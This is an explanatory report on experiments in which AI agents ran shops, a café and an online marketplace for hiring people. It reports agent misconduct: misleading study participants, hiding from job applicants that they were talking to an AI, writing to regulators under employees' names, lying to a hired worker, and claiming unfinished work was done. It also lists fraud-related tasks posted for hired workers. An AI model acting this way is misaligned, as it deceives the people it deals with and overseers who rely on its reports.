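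These results are more than a year old, and newer robots may be much better. An operator who wants a robot for the shop should ask to see unedited trials there, with a count of how often somebody had to step in.

### Physical work that an agent can already order

Agents can do more in buildings that people have arranged for machines. In an automated laboratory, samples sit in standard trays, instruments have fixed positions, and a customer can submit an experiment as data. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Software first checked that the machines could carry out each design. Ginkgo's laboratory then made and tested the mixtures and returned the results to the model. The companies said this reduced the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the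 previous best method. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

The laboratory's software kept track of where the robot arms were, so GPT-5 didn't have to. Its task was to choose useful experiments, which is much closer to what language models do well. This arrangement would be less useful for a job that requires an unusual container or judging whether a sample looks wrong.

Warehouses offer a similar service to shops. Once somebody has delivered the operator's stock of candles to a fulfilment company, the company can store them and post each order that arrives through its software. The agent only has to pass on the right product code and address. Machines do part of the work and employees do much of the picking and packing, without direction from the agent.

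In the corner shop, connected devices give the agent a few physical abilities. It can turn down the heating, read the fridge temperature, print price labels, and unlock the door for a delivery driver at six in the morning. These actions take little skill, but some are risky. If the agent unlocks the door for a thief, it can't undo the theft. Someone also still has to unpack the deliveries and fill the shelves.

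## What happens when an agent plans and people do the physical work?

The most dependable way to fill shelves is still to have a person do it. In four experiments since 2025, agents made many of the decisions while people did the physical work, though many of these people did more than manual labor. They were volunteers in one experiment, staff of two companies in another, and workers the agents had recruited in the other two.

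### Volunteers in the AI Village

The AI Village started in spring 2025 with four agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Their goal was to raise money for a charity of their choice. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that in 30 days, at about two hours a day, they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, including setting up the donation page, posting on Twitter and sending out a press release.

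Raising money online required no physical work, so visitors to the project's open chat mainly contributed advice. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wanted to thank donors, it wrote the email, made up an address and then tried to work out why the email wouldn't send, until a visitor pointed out that the address didn't exist. One visitor offered to make phone calls, which the agents couldn't do because they had no phone. But visitors also asked the agents to make video games, watch cat videos and teach maths in Spanish, and the agents often did. The team had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. It's unclear whether the visitors saved the agents more time than they took up.

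The agents then chose to write a story and share it with 100 people in person, a goal that did require physical presence. They wasted more than eight hours on a contact list that one of them had made up, and then got 23 people to come to Dolores Park in San Francisco. People had to do whatever the performance required in the park.

Next, the agents competed to sell merchandise online and made about $200. The most successful, running on Claude Opus 4, made a profit of $126. Comparing this with the $2,000 raised for charity is a poor measure of how much the helpers contributed, because the team closed the chat halfway through the merchandise goal, as Tekofsky notes. People also give to charity for different reasons than they buy T-shirts.

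Even with the chat closed, the project's staff set the goals, replaced weak models with newer ones and stepped in when agents gave up or got stuck on technical problems. When the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment, the staff stopped the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

### Project Vend

In the same spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

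Claudius could also email Andon Labs' staff to ask them to restock the fridge, or email wholesalers. The staff posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, and the email tool couldn't reach anyone else (Anthropic). This first phase therefore provides little evidence of how an agent deals with real suppliers.

The shop lost money, and Claudius made several mistakes that a robot arm wouldn't have prevented. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes that employees had asked for and sold them at a loss. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers. It later announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

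Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The operators gave the agent software for tracking customers and showed it what it had paid for each item. They also instructed it to research a product before quoting a price or a delivery date. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic still did not give the agent a way to pay, so that a person would check each purchase.

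The operators also tried to replace some human supervision with a second agent, called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, both agents were ready to agree. A colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

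Part of the improvement came from people. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver to put logos on the metal cubes in-house, which made it much easier to sell some of them at a profit. Staff in each city stocked the shelves. Anthropic's employees also became easier customers as they grew tired of pressing for discounts. When Anthropic handed the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, they talked it into giving away its whole stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

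### Andon Market

An agent had much more to manage at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood, which opened in April 2026. The shop has a three-year lease, and the company gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a company card and told it to make a profit. Luna also has email, a phone line and security cameras, and in August it was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Andon Labs planned to switch to newer models as they came out (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

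Luna decided to sell books, candles, games and prints. It advertised for staff on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It hired two full-time workers (Fortune (2026)), who greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026)). Luna sends them tasks on Slack and asks them for photos of the shop. It also found painters through Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites a Bloomberg report. At one point, it picked a painter based in Afghanistan.

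These are impressive steps for an agent, but the resulting shop was odd. A visitor in April found empty front windows, no signs, no price tags and many candles (The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026)). Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It scheduled too few people for the weekend rush until the team discussed it. The day after the opening, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in.

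The shop's setup also made it hard for employees to sell things. They apparently weren't told the prices, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna (SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026)). In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken.

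An ordinary shop assistant would have sold the mugs in a minute. The employee was physically able to make the sale and knew how, but only the agent had the authority, and it wasn't running. If an operator wants people to cover for an agent, they need permission to act when it fails.

### The dismissal in August

One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy in the spring and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after more guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker.

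The Next Web says that Luna had until then issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, whereas Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, says that it let the lateness continue without a warning. Either way, the order of events suggests that the company did much of the deciding. It noticed the problem, pointed Luna to the relevant rule and asked a leading question. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also thought that people had led Luna to the decision.

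Luna's control over the worker had been weak in other ways too. It approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew the approval, but the worker went anyway. Another time it told the worker to stop because nobody else was minding the shop. After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The episode therefore shows an agent failing at routine management rather than being ruthless. The failure lasted several months, even though the agent had cameras on the shop and its own rules on file.

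### What the shop would need to earn

By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna had calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. That looks too low if it means sales. Rent of $7,500 a month is about $250 a day. The shop's website lists 56 opening hours a week (Andon Market), and one person covering them at an assumed $20 an hour would cost another $160 a day. Sales of $500 would then leave $90 a day for stock, taxes and running the model. If goods cost half their selling price, the shop needs sales of about $820 a day to cover the rent and one worker, which is about 29 of its $28 mugs.

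Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By August the shop still hadn't made a profit, and Andon Labs said it had never expected one. A reporter who visited in September found the shop empty of customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

### Andon Café

Andon Labs' Stockholm café opened on April 18, 2026, under an agent called Mona (Business Today (2026)). Mona ran on Google's Gemini and started with a little over $21,000. The company has since changed the model, so the café's early and later results don't measure the same agent. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired baristas, who receive its instructions on Slack. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, thought the job advertisement was a joke because it appeared on April 1, but he got the job after a 30-minute interview with the agent (Newsbeast's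 *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*).

The café needed a police permit to put tables outside. Mona found that the police's online service did not require BankID, the Swedish identity app, so it could apply without proving its authority to do so. It submitted a sketch of the street outside, although it had never seen the street, and the police sent the sketch back. The developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of this in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The sketch failed because Mona couldn't see, but Mona eventually got the permit, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

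Mona's ordering was worse than its paperwork. In the first week, it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid spoilage, it replaced fresh tomatoes with 22.5 kg of canned ones, for sandwiches that were supposed to be fresh. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. When it needed to change an order, it sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY".

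The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in its first two weeks, while Mona also wrote to city regulators under two employees' names (PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*). By May, less than $5,000 of the budget remained, though much of the rest had gone to one-time setup costs (Daily Sabah).

The café served about 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. At the early average of roughly 48 kronor per customer, ten purchases bring in about $50, which has to cover the coffee, the rent and the baristas as well as the model.

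### The work that operators' staff do

Petersson describes these businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune. But the company's own staff did a good deal of work that an unsupervised agent would have had to do itself or leave undone.

| Experiment | What the operator's staff did | What other people did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Set goals, replaced models, redirected stuck agents, stopped misleading messages | Gave advice in the chat, donated, bought merchandise, came to the park |
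| Project Vend | Restocked fridges, played wholesalers, checked purchases, bought the laser engraver, removed an impostor "CEO" | Reported thefts, explained laws, tried to trick the agent |
| Andon Market | Signed the lease, obtained permits, employed the workers, arranged pay for cancelled shifts, prompted and carried out the dismissal | Served customers, stocked shelves, photographed the shop |
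| Andon Café | Signed the lease and supplied the money | Made the coffee, objected to bad orders, added items to the menu |

The legal work matters most for claims of autonomy. Luna chose its employees, but Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company says it does this so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. That policy seems right, but it means Luna has never had to handle employment law by itself. If Luna cancels a shift at short notice, people at the company sort out the pay.

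By contrast, *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post published under Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. According to the post, in one week Luna approved art consignment deals, staff schedule changes, and orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. It turned to "the Board" when a checkout tool broke. The Next Web, however, writes that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt.

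The Next Web overstates its case, because Luna's choices of stock and staff had consequences, and Luna apparently made them without being told what to choose. But counting decisions would overstate Luna's independence. An agent can make 50 purchases alone and still depend on one person to notice that the shop keeps opening late. An operator who wants to copy the arrangement needs to know how often that person stepped in and how long each problem took. These hours are easy to leave out of a shop's accounts, especially if the company's founders worked them.

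### Missing bodies and bad management

Most of the failures in these experiments had little to do with the agents' lack of a body.

| Failure | Main cause | Would being on site have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sketch that the police returned | No view of the street | Yes |
| 120 eggs and no stove | Not checking what the kitchen had | Probably, but a list of equipment would have done |
| Thousands of gloves and napkins | Memory | Perhaps, because full cupboards are a reminder |
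| Bread ordered too late | Planning | No |
| 17 late arrivals | Memory | No, because Luna had cameras |
| Mugs that the employee couldn't sell | No authority for staff when the agent was offline | No |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Judgement | No |
| The onion contract | Ignorance of an obscure law | No |

Hanna Petersson, who works on the café at Andon Labs, blames the repeat orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. When old orders drop out of it, Mona can no longer take them into account. This explanation is plausible, and a simple remedy would be a stock list that the software updates after each delivery and shows to Mona before each order, so that she wouldn't have to rely on old orders staying in the context window. Project Vend improved after a similar change gave Claudius constant access to what it had paid.

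More memory wouldn't have solved every problem. A person told about the eggs would normally think of returning them or giving them away before putting them in an oven. Claudius could see in the conversation that almost all its customers were getting the employee discount, agreed that this was a problem, and later went back to offering discounts. The gains in Project Vend's second phase suggest that better models may fix at least some of these errors, though Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time as the model.

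People did the physical work throughout, however, so the table can't show how important that work is. Without staff, the café's agent would have sold no coffee, however good its memory, but the café always had a barista. The agents' failures therefore show what goes wrong after an operator has solved the physical problem.

### What the workers knew

The baristas knew that the oven would make the eggs explode, that the kitchen had no stove and that nobody wanted canned tomatoes in a fresh sandwich. None of this was secret, and the model's training data surely included plenty about eggs, but the model didn't apply that information to this particular kitchen. The baristas did so without effort because they were physically there.

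The staff's corrections often came too late to save money. They objected to the eggs after the delivery, and Grzelczak has displayed such purchases, including ten litres of cooking oil and nine litres of canned coconut milk, on what he calls a "wall of shame" (Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*). An operator could catch more of these purchases by having the agent send each unusual order to the staff before it goes to the supplier. The check takes a barista half a minute and uses knowledge that the agent would otherwise get only from its mistakes.

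Staff can correct more of an agent's mistakes when they have more freedom. Grzelczak says that Mona is a surprisingly good boss, communicative and open to his opinions, and that he can put his own items on the menu. He also says that it sends messages late at night and doesn't always handle leave properly. In San Francisco, where staff couldn't take a payment on their own, some workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting" (Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*). Two workplaces are too few to show that freedom made the difference, but the café's staff at least had a chance to overrule the agent's mistakes.

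This should make an operator cautious about replacing such workers with machines. A robot that followed instructions perfectly would have put the eggs in the oven. To replace the barista, the operator would need both a robot that can make coffee and something that can recognize foolish instructions, which these agents were already bad at. A second agent might do some of that, but Seymour Cash, a supervisor that shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses, approved most of what it should have stopped.

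Workers aren't perfect supervisors either. Local knowledge helps an agent when the people who have it want the business to work, but the employee who kept arriving late had little reason to remind Luna of the policy it had forgotten. Claudius' customers knew a great deal about its weaknesses, and many used that knowledge to get cheap metal cubes.

### Publicity and single runs

Barmann describes Andon Market as a store with no clear purpose except marketing the company behind it, and some evidence supports this view. The shop's website advertises its coverage in the *New York Times* and on television. The company promises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in its profile on its investor's site (Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*), and in September it announced it was opening up its platform. It has a commercial reason to make its agents look independent, though amusing failures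 also attract press coverage.

The company replies that it wants to see how models behave in situations it expects to become common, as Axel Backlund, its other co-founder, told ABC News (Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026)). The launch post presents the shop as a safety exercise that documents failures and tests how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have, according to the summary in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Petersson addressed the dismissal in *Inc.*, saying that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, so it's worth finding out early what happens when models can fire people. Even Barmann allows that the stunt may be a preview of ordinary businesses.

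An experiment done for publicity can still be informative, so its design matters more than its motive. Each business ran only once, with no similar human-managed shop for comparison, and many new cafés with human managers also lose money. Tekofsky calls the events in the AI Village "existence proofs", and the term also fits these businesses. One run shows that an agent can hire a barista or forget a policy, but not how often agents would do so.

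Luna and Mona ran on models from different companies, but both bought far too much and lost track of what they had decided, so these failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model. They could still come from a weakness in Andon Labs' own software, which the two agents presumably share.

Publicity must also have raised sales by attracting curious visitors, as it did at the shop, according to Luna's post. Neither business made money despite this, so the losses are more convincing evidence than the early takings. The café went from dozens of customers a day to fewer than ten purchases, which is roughly what one would expect as the novelty wore off, though a change of season or worse service could also explain the drop.

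A complete record of interventions would make the dispute over autonomy easier to settle. In April, a sceptic on the discussion site Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's. Luna replied in a post with a few examples of its own decisions. A prospective operator would learn much more from a list of every time a person reminded, corrected or overruled the agent, with the minutes spent. Andon Labs' staff are best placed to keep that list.

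## What happens when agents hire strangers online?

The agents that ran a shop and a café could ask employees to do the physical work. An agent without staff can try to hire a stranger for each errand. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website for this purpose, in February 2026. Within weeks, hundreds of thousands of people had signed up to work for agents, but there was very little work for them.

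### From a search to a payment

Suppose the corner shop's agent needs someone to collect a parcel from the post office. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how it could hire someone through RentAHuman. The operator connects the agent to the site through MCP or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The agent can then search for workers by location, skills and hourly rate and message one directly, or post the task as a "bounty" and choose from the people who apply.

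The site holds the payment in escrow until the job is done. The worker collects the parcel and uploads proof, typically a photo that records the time or place. Once the agent accepts the proof, the site takes its cut and pays the worker. An operator can let the agent do all this without approving any step.

Many of the early tasks were more like publicity than errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions a parcel pickup, but also $100 for holding up a sign saying an AI had paid for it. A few weeks later, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, holding signs in public had become the site's usual job.

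### Many workers and little work

Early on, the site displayed about 164,000 workers and only 81 agents, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. Becher reports that by March 11 it had more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties.

Even 11,300 probably overstates the number of tasks, because the site seems to count every opening as a bounty. A single posting that asks 500 people to follow a social media account has 500 openings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected all 303 postings publicly visible on February 20. Together they had 12,049 openings, exactly the number of "total bounties" shown on the site's homepage that day.

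The number of finished jobs is in dispute. Tani told Becher that workers had completed more than 5,500. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) cites the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, which reported that a researcher had downloaded the site's data in February, when anyone could read it without a password, and that every profile showed zero bookings. Of 500,000 profiles, more than 400,000 were duplicates.

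Artificial Studio sells AI tools and reports all this second-hand. "Booking" may also refer only to direct hires, in which case the zeros would exclude posted tasks. But Tani's figure is hard to reconcile with the postings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected. Only 37 of those postings were marked as completed, and 35 of the 37 recorded no worker in any opening.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, spent two days looking for work on the site. He asked for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but got no reply. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Finally, he accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The contact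 changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and when he arrived, the flyers weren't ready. He earned nothing, and every task he found was advertising for an AI start-up.

Tasks could fail even when many people applied for them. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 parcel pickup in San Francisco that had 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. With so many applicants, the delay probably came from choosing one or from the pickup itself.

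The site is still running, though it no longer relies only on agents for customers. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* describes a three-person company that joined the investor's spring 2026 programme and collects data for AI and robotics companies, such as recordings of household chores. The company has also tried an AI-managed laundromat. Its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises sign campaigns and user tests to human customers as well. The homepage claims more than 787,000 profiles, close to the 776,000 reported in July, but gives no number of completed tasks.

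### Who wrote the 303 postings

Mehta and Deshkumar used each posting's identifier to tell how it had reached the site. Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the web page, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. They call the last two routes "programmatic", and these account for 99 postings, or 32.7%.

Agents didn't necessarily decide to post those 99 tasks. A person can write a task and send it through the API, or tell an agent exactly what to post through MCP. Conversely, an agent that operates a browser looks like a web user. The study calls 32.7% a lower bound on programmatic activity, but the share of tasks that agents chose by themselves could be higher or lower.

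There is better evidence that software was at least involved. The typical gap between consecutive postings was four minutes on the programmatic routes and 34 minutes on the web. One account, using three different names, posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Some postings told workers to submit results to an address that always refers to the computer using it, so a worker's report would never have left their own machine. A person who read the posting before it went up might have noticed the mistake. But a simple script with no language model could have produced all these patterns.

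The site labeled 300 of the 303 postings as coming from a "human", including all 99 programmatic ones, so workers couldn't tell from the label whether a posting was programmatic.

### Abuse, and figures that disagree

The two researchers separately judged whether each posting was relevant to security, meaning roughly that it could help with fraud, deception or spying. They then sorted the relevant ones into six classes.

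| Type of task | Postings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts about places or people | 12 | $10 |
| Opening accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Faking interest on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Signing up to exploit referral rewards | 5 | $4 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Getting around login codes | 1 | $60 |

The study's headline price of $25 is the median for all postings, not just abusive ones. The typical abusive task probably cost less, since 30 of the 35 abusive postings belong to classes with median prices of $13 or less.

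Some of the tasks also look harmless. Seven of the 12 fact-checking tasks asked workers to phone a public library, apparently to confirm its opening hours. The researchers also counted a request to bring a cold drink to a man in Barcelona. These errands could have been part of a larger scheme, but nothing in the study shows that they were.

Several of the study's figures conflict with each other.

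| What Mehta and Deshkumar counted | The conflicting figures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive postings | 35 across the six classes, but 51 in the test of screening rules | None given |
| Applications | 50,953 in the text, but 29,953 in a table | The smaller number matches the sum of the three routes |
| Postings with workers | 295 in the text, but a table lists 85 as assigned, completed or partly filled | 295 is probably the number of openings filled |
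| Tasks done on site | 14 postings, described as 8.3% of the total | 14 would be 4.6%, and 8.3% would be 25 postings |

If workers filled 295 of the 12,049 openings, the fill rate was 2.4%, but another table in the study gives 0.8%. Either way, at least 97% of the openings went unfilled.

The reported agreement between the researchers is also too high. They disagreed on 24 of the 303 postings, so they agreed on 92%. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But most postings were harmless, so the researchers would often agree by chance. If each had flagged about 51 postings at random, they would still have agreed on 72% of the 303, which puts kappa at about 0.7. That is still decent agreement.

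To test whether simple screening would help, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that check for features such as requests to open accounts, contact outside the site, or many openings at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 postings (17.2%), 51 of which the researchers counted as abusive.

This result is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the postings and then tested them on those same postings. They also reconsidered two borderline postings because the rules had flagged them, and decided that both were abusive. On new postings, the rules would probably miss more abuse and raise more false alarms, and people could learn to reword their tasks to evade them. Still, some of the postings were so blatant that any screening should have caught them.

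People hired strangers online for dubious jobs long before agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for human customers. On RentAHuman, the figure was 12% or 17%, depending on which count is right. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but it gives no reason to think a site built for agents attracts more abuse than others.

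### Who is responsible when the worker doesn't know the purpose

An agent could split a harmful plan into errands that each look innocent and give them to different workers. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that in some such cases nobody would be guilty of the resulting crime. The agent can't be guilty, because the law doesn't treat software as a person with intentions. The workers may not know about the plan, the developer didn't foresee the crime, and the operator may have only told the agent to "make me lots of money".

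If the operator wanted the crime, the existing rule on innocent agents applies. Someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime counts as having committed it. Krook, who writes mostly about English law, gives the example of a man who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, not the wife. An operator who reaches the unwitting worker through software is in much the same position as the husband, and Krook agrees that this operator is liable.

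Under English law, a helper is guilty only if they know the essential facts that make the act a crime, but Krook thinks that a worker who suspects the truth and avoids asking may count as knowing. If the operator is anonymous, the police may also have a strong incentive to pursue the worker, who is the only person they can identify.

Criminal liability is hard to assign when an operator has a lawful goal and the agent comes up with the crime by itself. Krook considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Only one of the 20 outcomes is a clear yes, ten depend on what the person knew or intended, and nine are a no. This count exaggerates the problem, because five of the nine are for the agent, which can't be guilty in any scenario. Another is for an anonymous user, who escapes only because nobody can find them. A victim also doesn't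 need all four parties to be guilty. But Krook is right that criminal law has a gap when the user meant no harm and the worker knew nothing, because there may then be no guilty person.

The gap is wider than Krook suggests when the user wants one crime and the agent commits a worse one. Krook relies on a 1985 decision under which an accomplice was guilty of the further crime if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence that the accomplice intended to help.

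Victims may have more success in civil law, where they can claim compensation without proving a guilty mind. An operator is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and this causes foreseeable harm. Krook doubts that users can foresee what an agent will do, but courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. As more incidents become public, an operator who gives an agent money and permission to hire people, without setting limits, will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

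An operator's liability for a worker's own mistakes depends largely on whether the worker is an employee. Employers generally have to compensate people their employees harm in the course of their work, but those who hire independent contractors usually don't. Sites for small tasks prefer to treat workers as contractors. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, for example, says that its workers are independent contractors.

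Courts don't always accept such labels. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, cites the UK Supreme Court's 2021 decision that Uber drivers are "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their work. An agent that dictates every step leaves the worker even less freedom. But in January 2026 a court in Amsterdam ruled the other way on similar drivers, and a single half-hour errand looks much less like a job than regular driving does.

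The agent can't be a party to the worker's contract. The best candidate for the other party is probably the operator, for the same reason that people are bound by purchases their programs make. The operator would then owe the worker's fee as the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. But the worker has to find out who the operator is to claim the fee.

Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for commonly known risks. Strict liability for users has some appeal. Krook compares them to keepers of dangerous animals, who are responsible for the damage even if they tried to prevent it, and a user can at least limit what the agent spends and whom it hires. Strict liability for workers seems unfair because they know the least about the plan, and in the poisoned apple example it could make the wife guilty too.

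### What the worker risks

Escrow is meant to protect workers from going unpaid, but it doesn't help if they do the job before anyone has hired them. One of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, did it, and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect this is common, because 35 of the 37 completed postings show no worker hired. This is weak evidence, since a poster may also close a task that nobody has done. Workers can reduce the risk by waiting to be accepted, and the researchers suggest that the site should require posters to pay or formally reject applicants before closing a task.

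Workers can refuse a task, but they often lack the information to know when to. A barista can see that the kitchen has no stove and object to the eggs, but a stranger whom an agent asks to photograph a door doesn't know what the photo is for. Refusing also does little to stop a bad plan when 30 other people have applied. An employee's objection at least reaches someone with an interest in the business, whereas a stranger's refusal may reach only the agent.

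The work can also be dangerous, since it may mean going to an unfamiliar address for an unknown customer. Financial Express found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the site, so someone who slips while collecting a parcel may have to pay for their own treatment. Many people who most need the income can't get the work even if they're willing to take the risk. When the Iranian lawyer signed up, he learned from the site that tasks weren't available in his country.

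Workers would benefit from knowing who is hiring them, but they don't always have a right to know. EU law requires employers to tell employees in writing who employs them, but this doesn't cover genuine contractors, and countries can exempt very short jobs. The EU's rule that people should know when they are talking to an AI may apply to an agent's messages, but it wouldn't reveal who is behind the agent. Workers can't rely on asking, because an agent may lie. In one test, GPT-4 lied to a worker from TaskRabbit, another site for hiring help.

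Mehta and Deshkumar want the site to label automated posters correctly and show whether a task came through the web page, the API or MCP. This would take little work, because the site already has the information. But a worker who hasn't been paid or has been injured needs a person to complain to, whether or not the person who posted the task used an agent. The site could check each operator's identity, keep the name on file, and release it to a worker in a dispute.

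### What a hired stranger can do for a shop

Hired strangers give an agent hands and eyes, and sometimes a person with an identity document. They are most useful for a single errand that isn't urgent and is easy to check, such as photographing a shopfront. Running a shop requires many tasks in sequence, each finished on time. If a stranger has a 70% chance of completing an errand before the deadline, three errands in a row will all succeed only 34% of the time. Hiring two strangers for each errand would raise this to about 75%, if they fail independently, but could double the wages.

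Regular work also gets expensive. At the median price of $25, hiring someone to fill the shelves every day would cost about $750 a month before the site's fee. The agent would also have to let each new person in and explain where everything goes, whereas an employee would need the explanation only once.

The agent then has to check the work. A photo with a recorded time and place can show that a shelf was full at that moment, but not whether the tins at the back are out of date or whether the worker locked the door on leaving. The agent could hire a second stranger to check, but this costs more and takes longer, and the second stranger may not turn up either.

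An operator would usually do better to have the agent hire an established business, such as a courier or a cleaning company, which has a reputation to protect and often carries insurance. Luna found painters through an ordinary listings site. RentAHuman's poor record is therefore weak evidence of how much physical work an agent can arrange. That record also offers little protection against misuse, because a harmful plan, unlike a shop, may need only one person to turn up once.

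## Do agents know what they cannot do?

An agent will hire someone to collect a parcel only if it recognises that it can't do so itself. Agents sometimes get this wrong, for example by promising to deliver goods in person. More often, they report that they have finished work when they haven't.

### Why a model can be wrong about itself

A language model learns mostly from text by people, who can act physically and make phone calls. When a shopkeeper in a story offers to call the wholesaler, a call usually follows. A model that has learned this pattern may make the same offer even if its harness has no phone line. Developers also train models to describe themselves as AI systems, but this training can't teach a model which tools it will have, because operators choose the tools later and often change them.

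The operator can list the agent's tools in the prompt, though the agent may still lose track of them. Anthropic told Claudius, the agent that ran its office shop, that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs would do the physical work, but Claudius later claimed to have a body.

Agents also depend on their tools to find out whether an action worked. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that submitted a product return in an online shop and received a success message that the researchers had forged. The agent declared the job finished without checking the order's status, which would have shown that the return had not gone through.

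Training may add another problem, because a grader who sees only a model's final report will reward a convincing false report as much as a true one. Smyth and colleagues, whose test is described below, cite research suggesting that this kind of training can lead models to put completing a task ahead of being honest.

### Four cases

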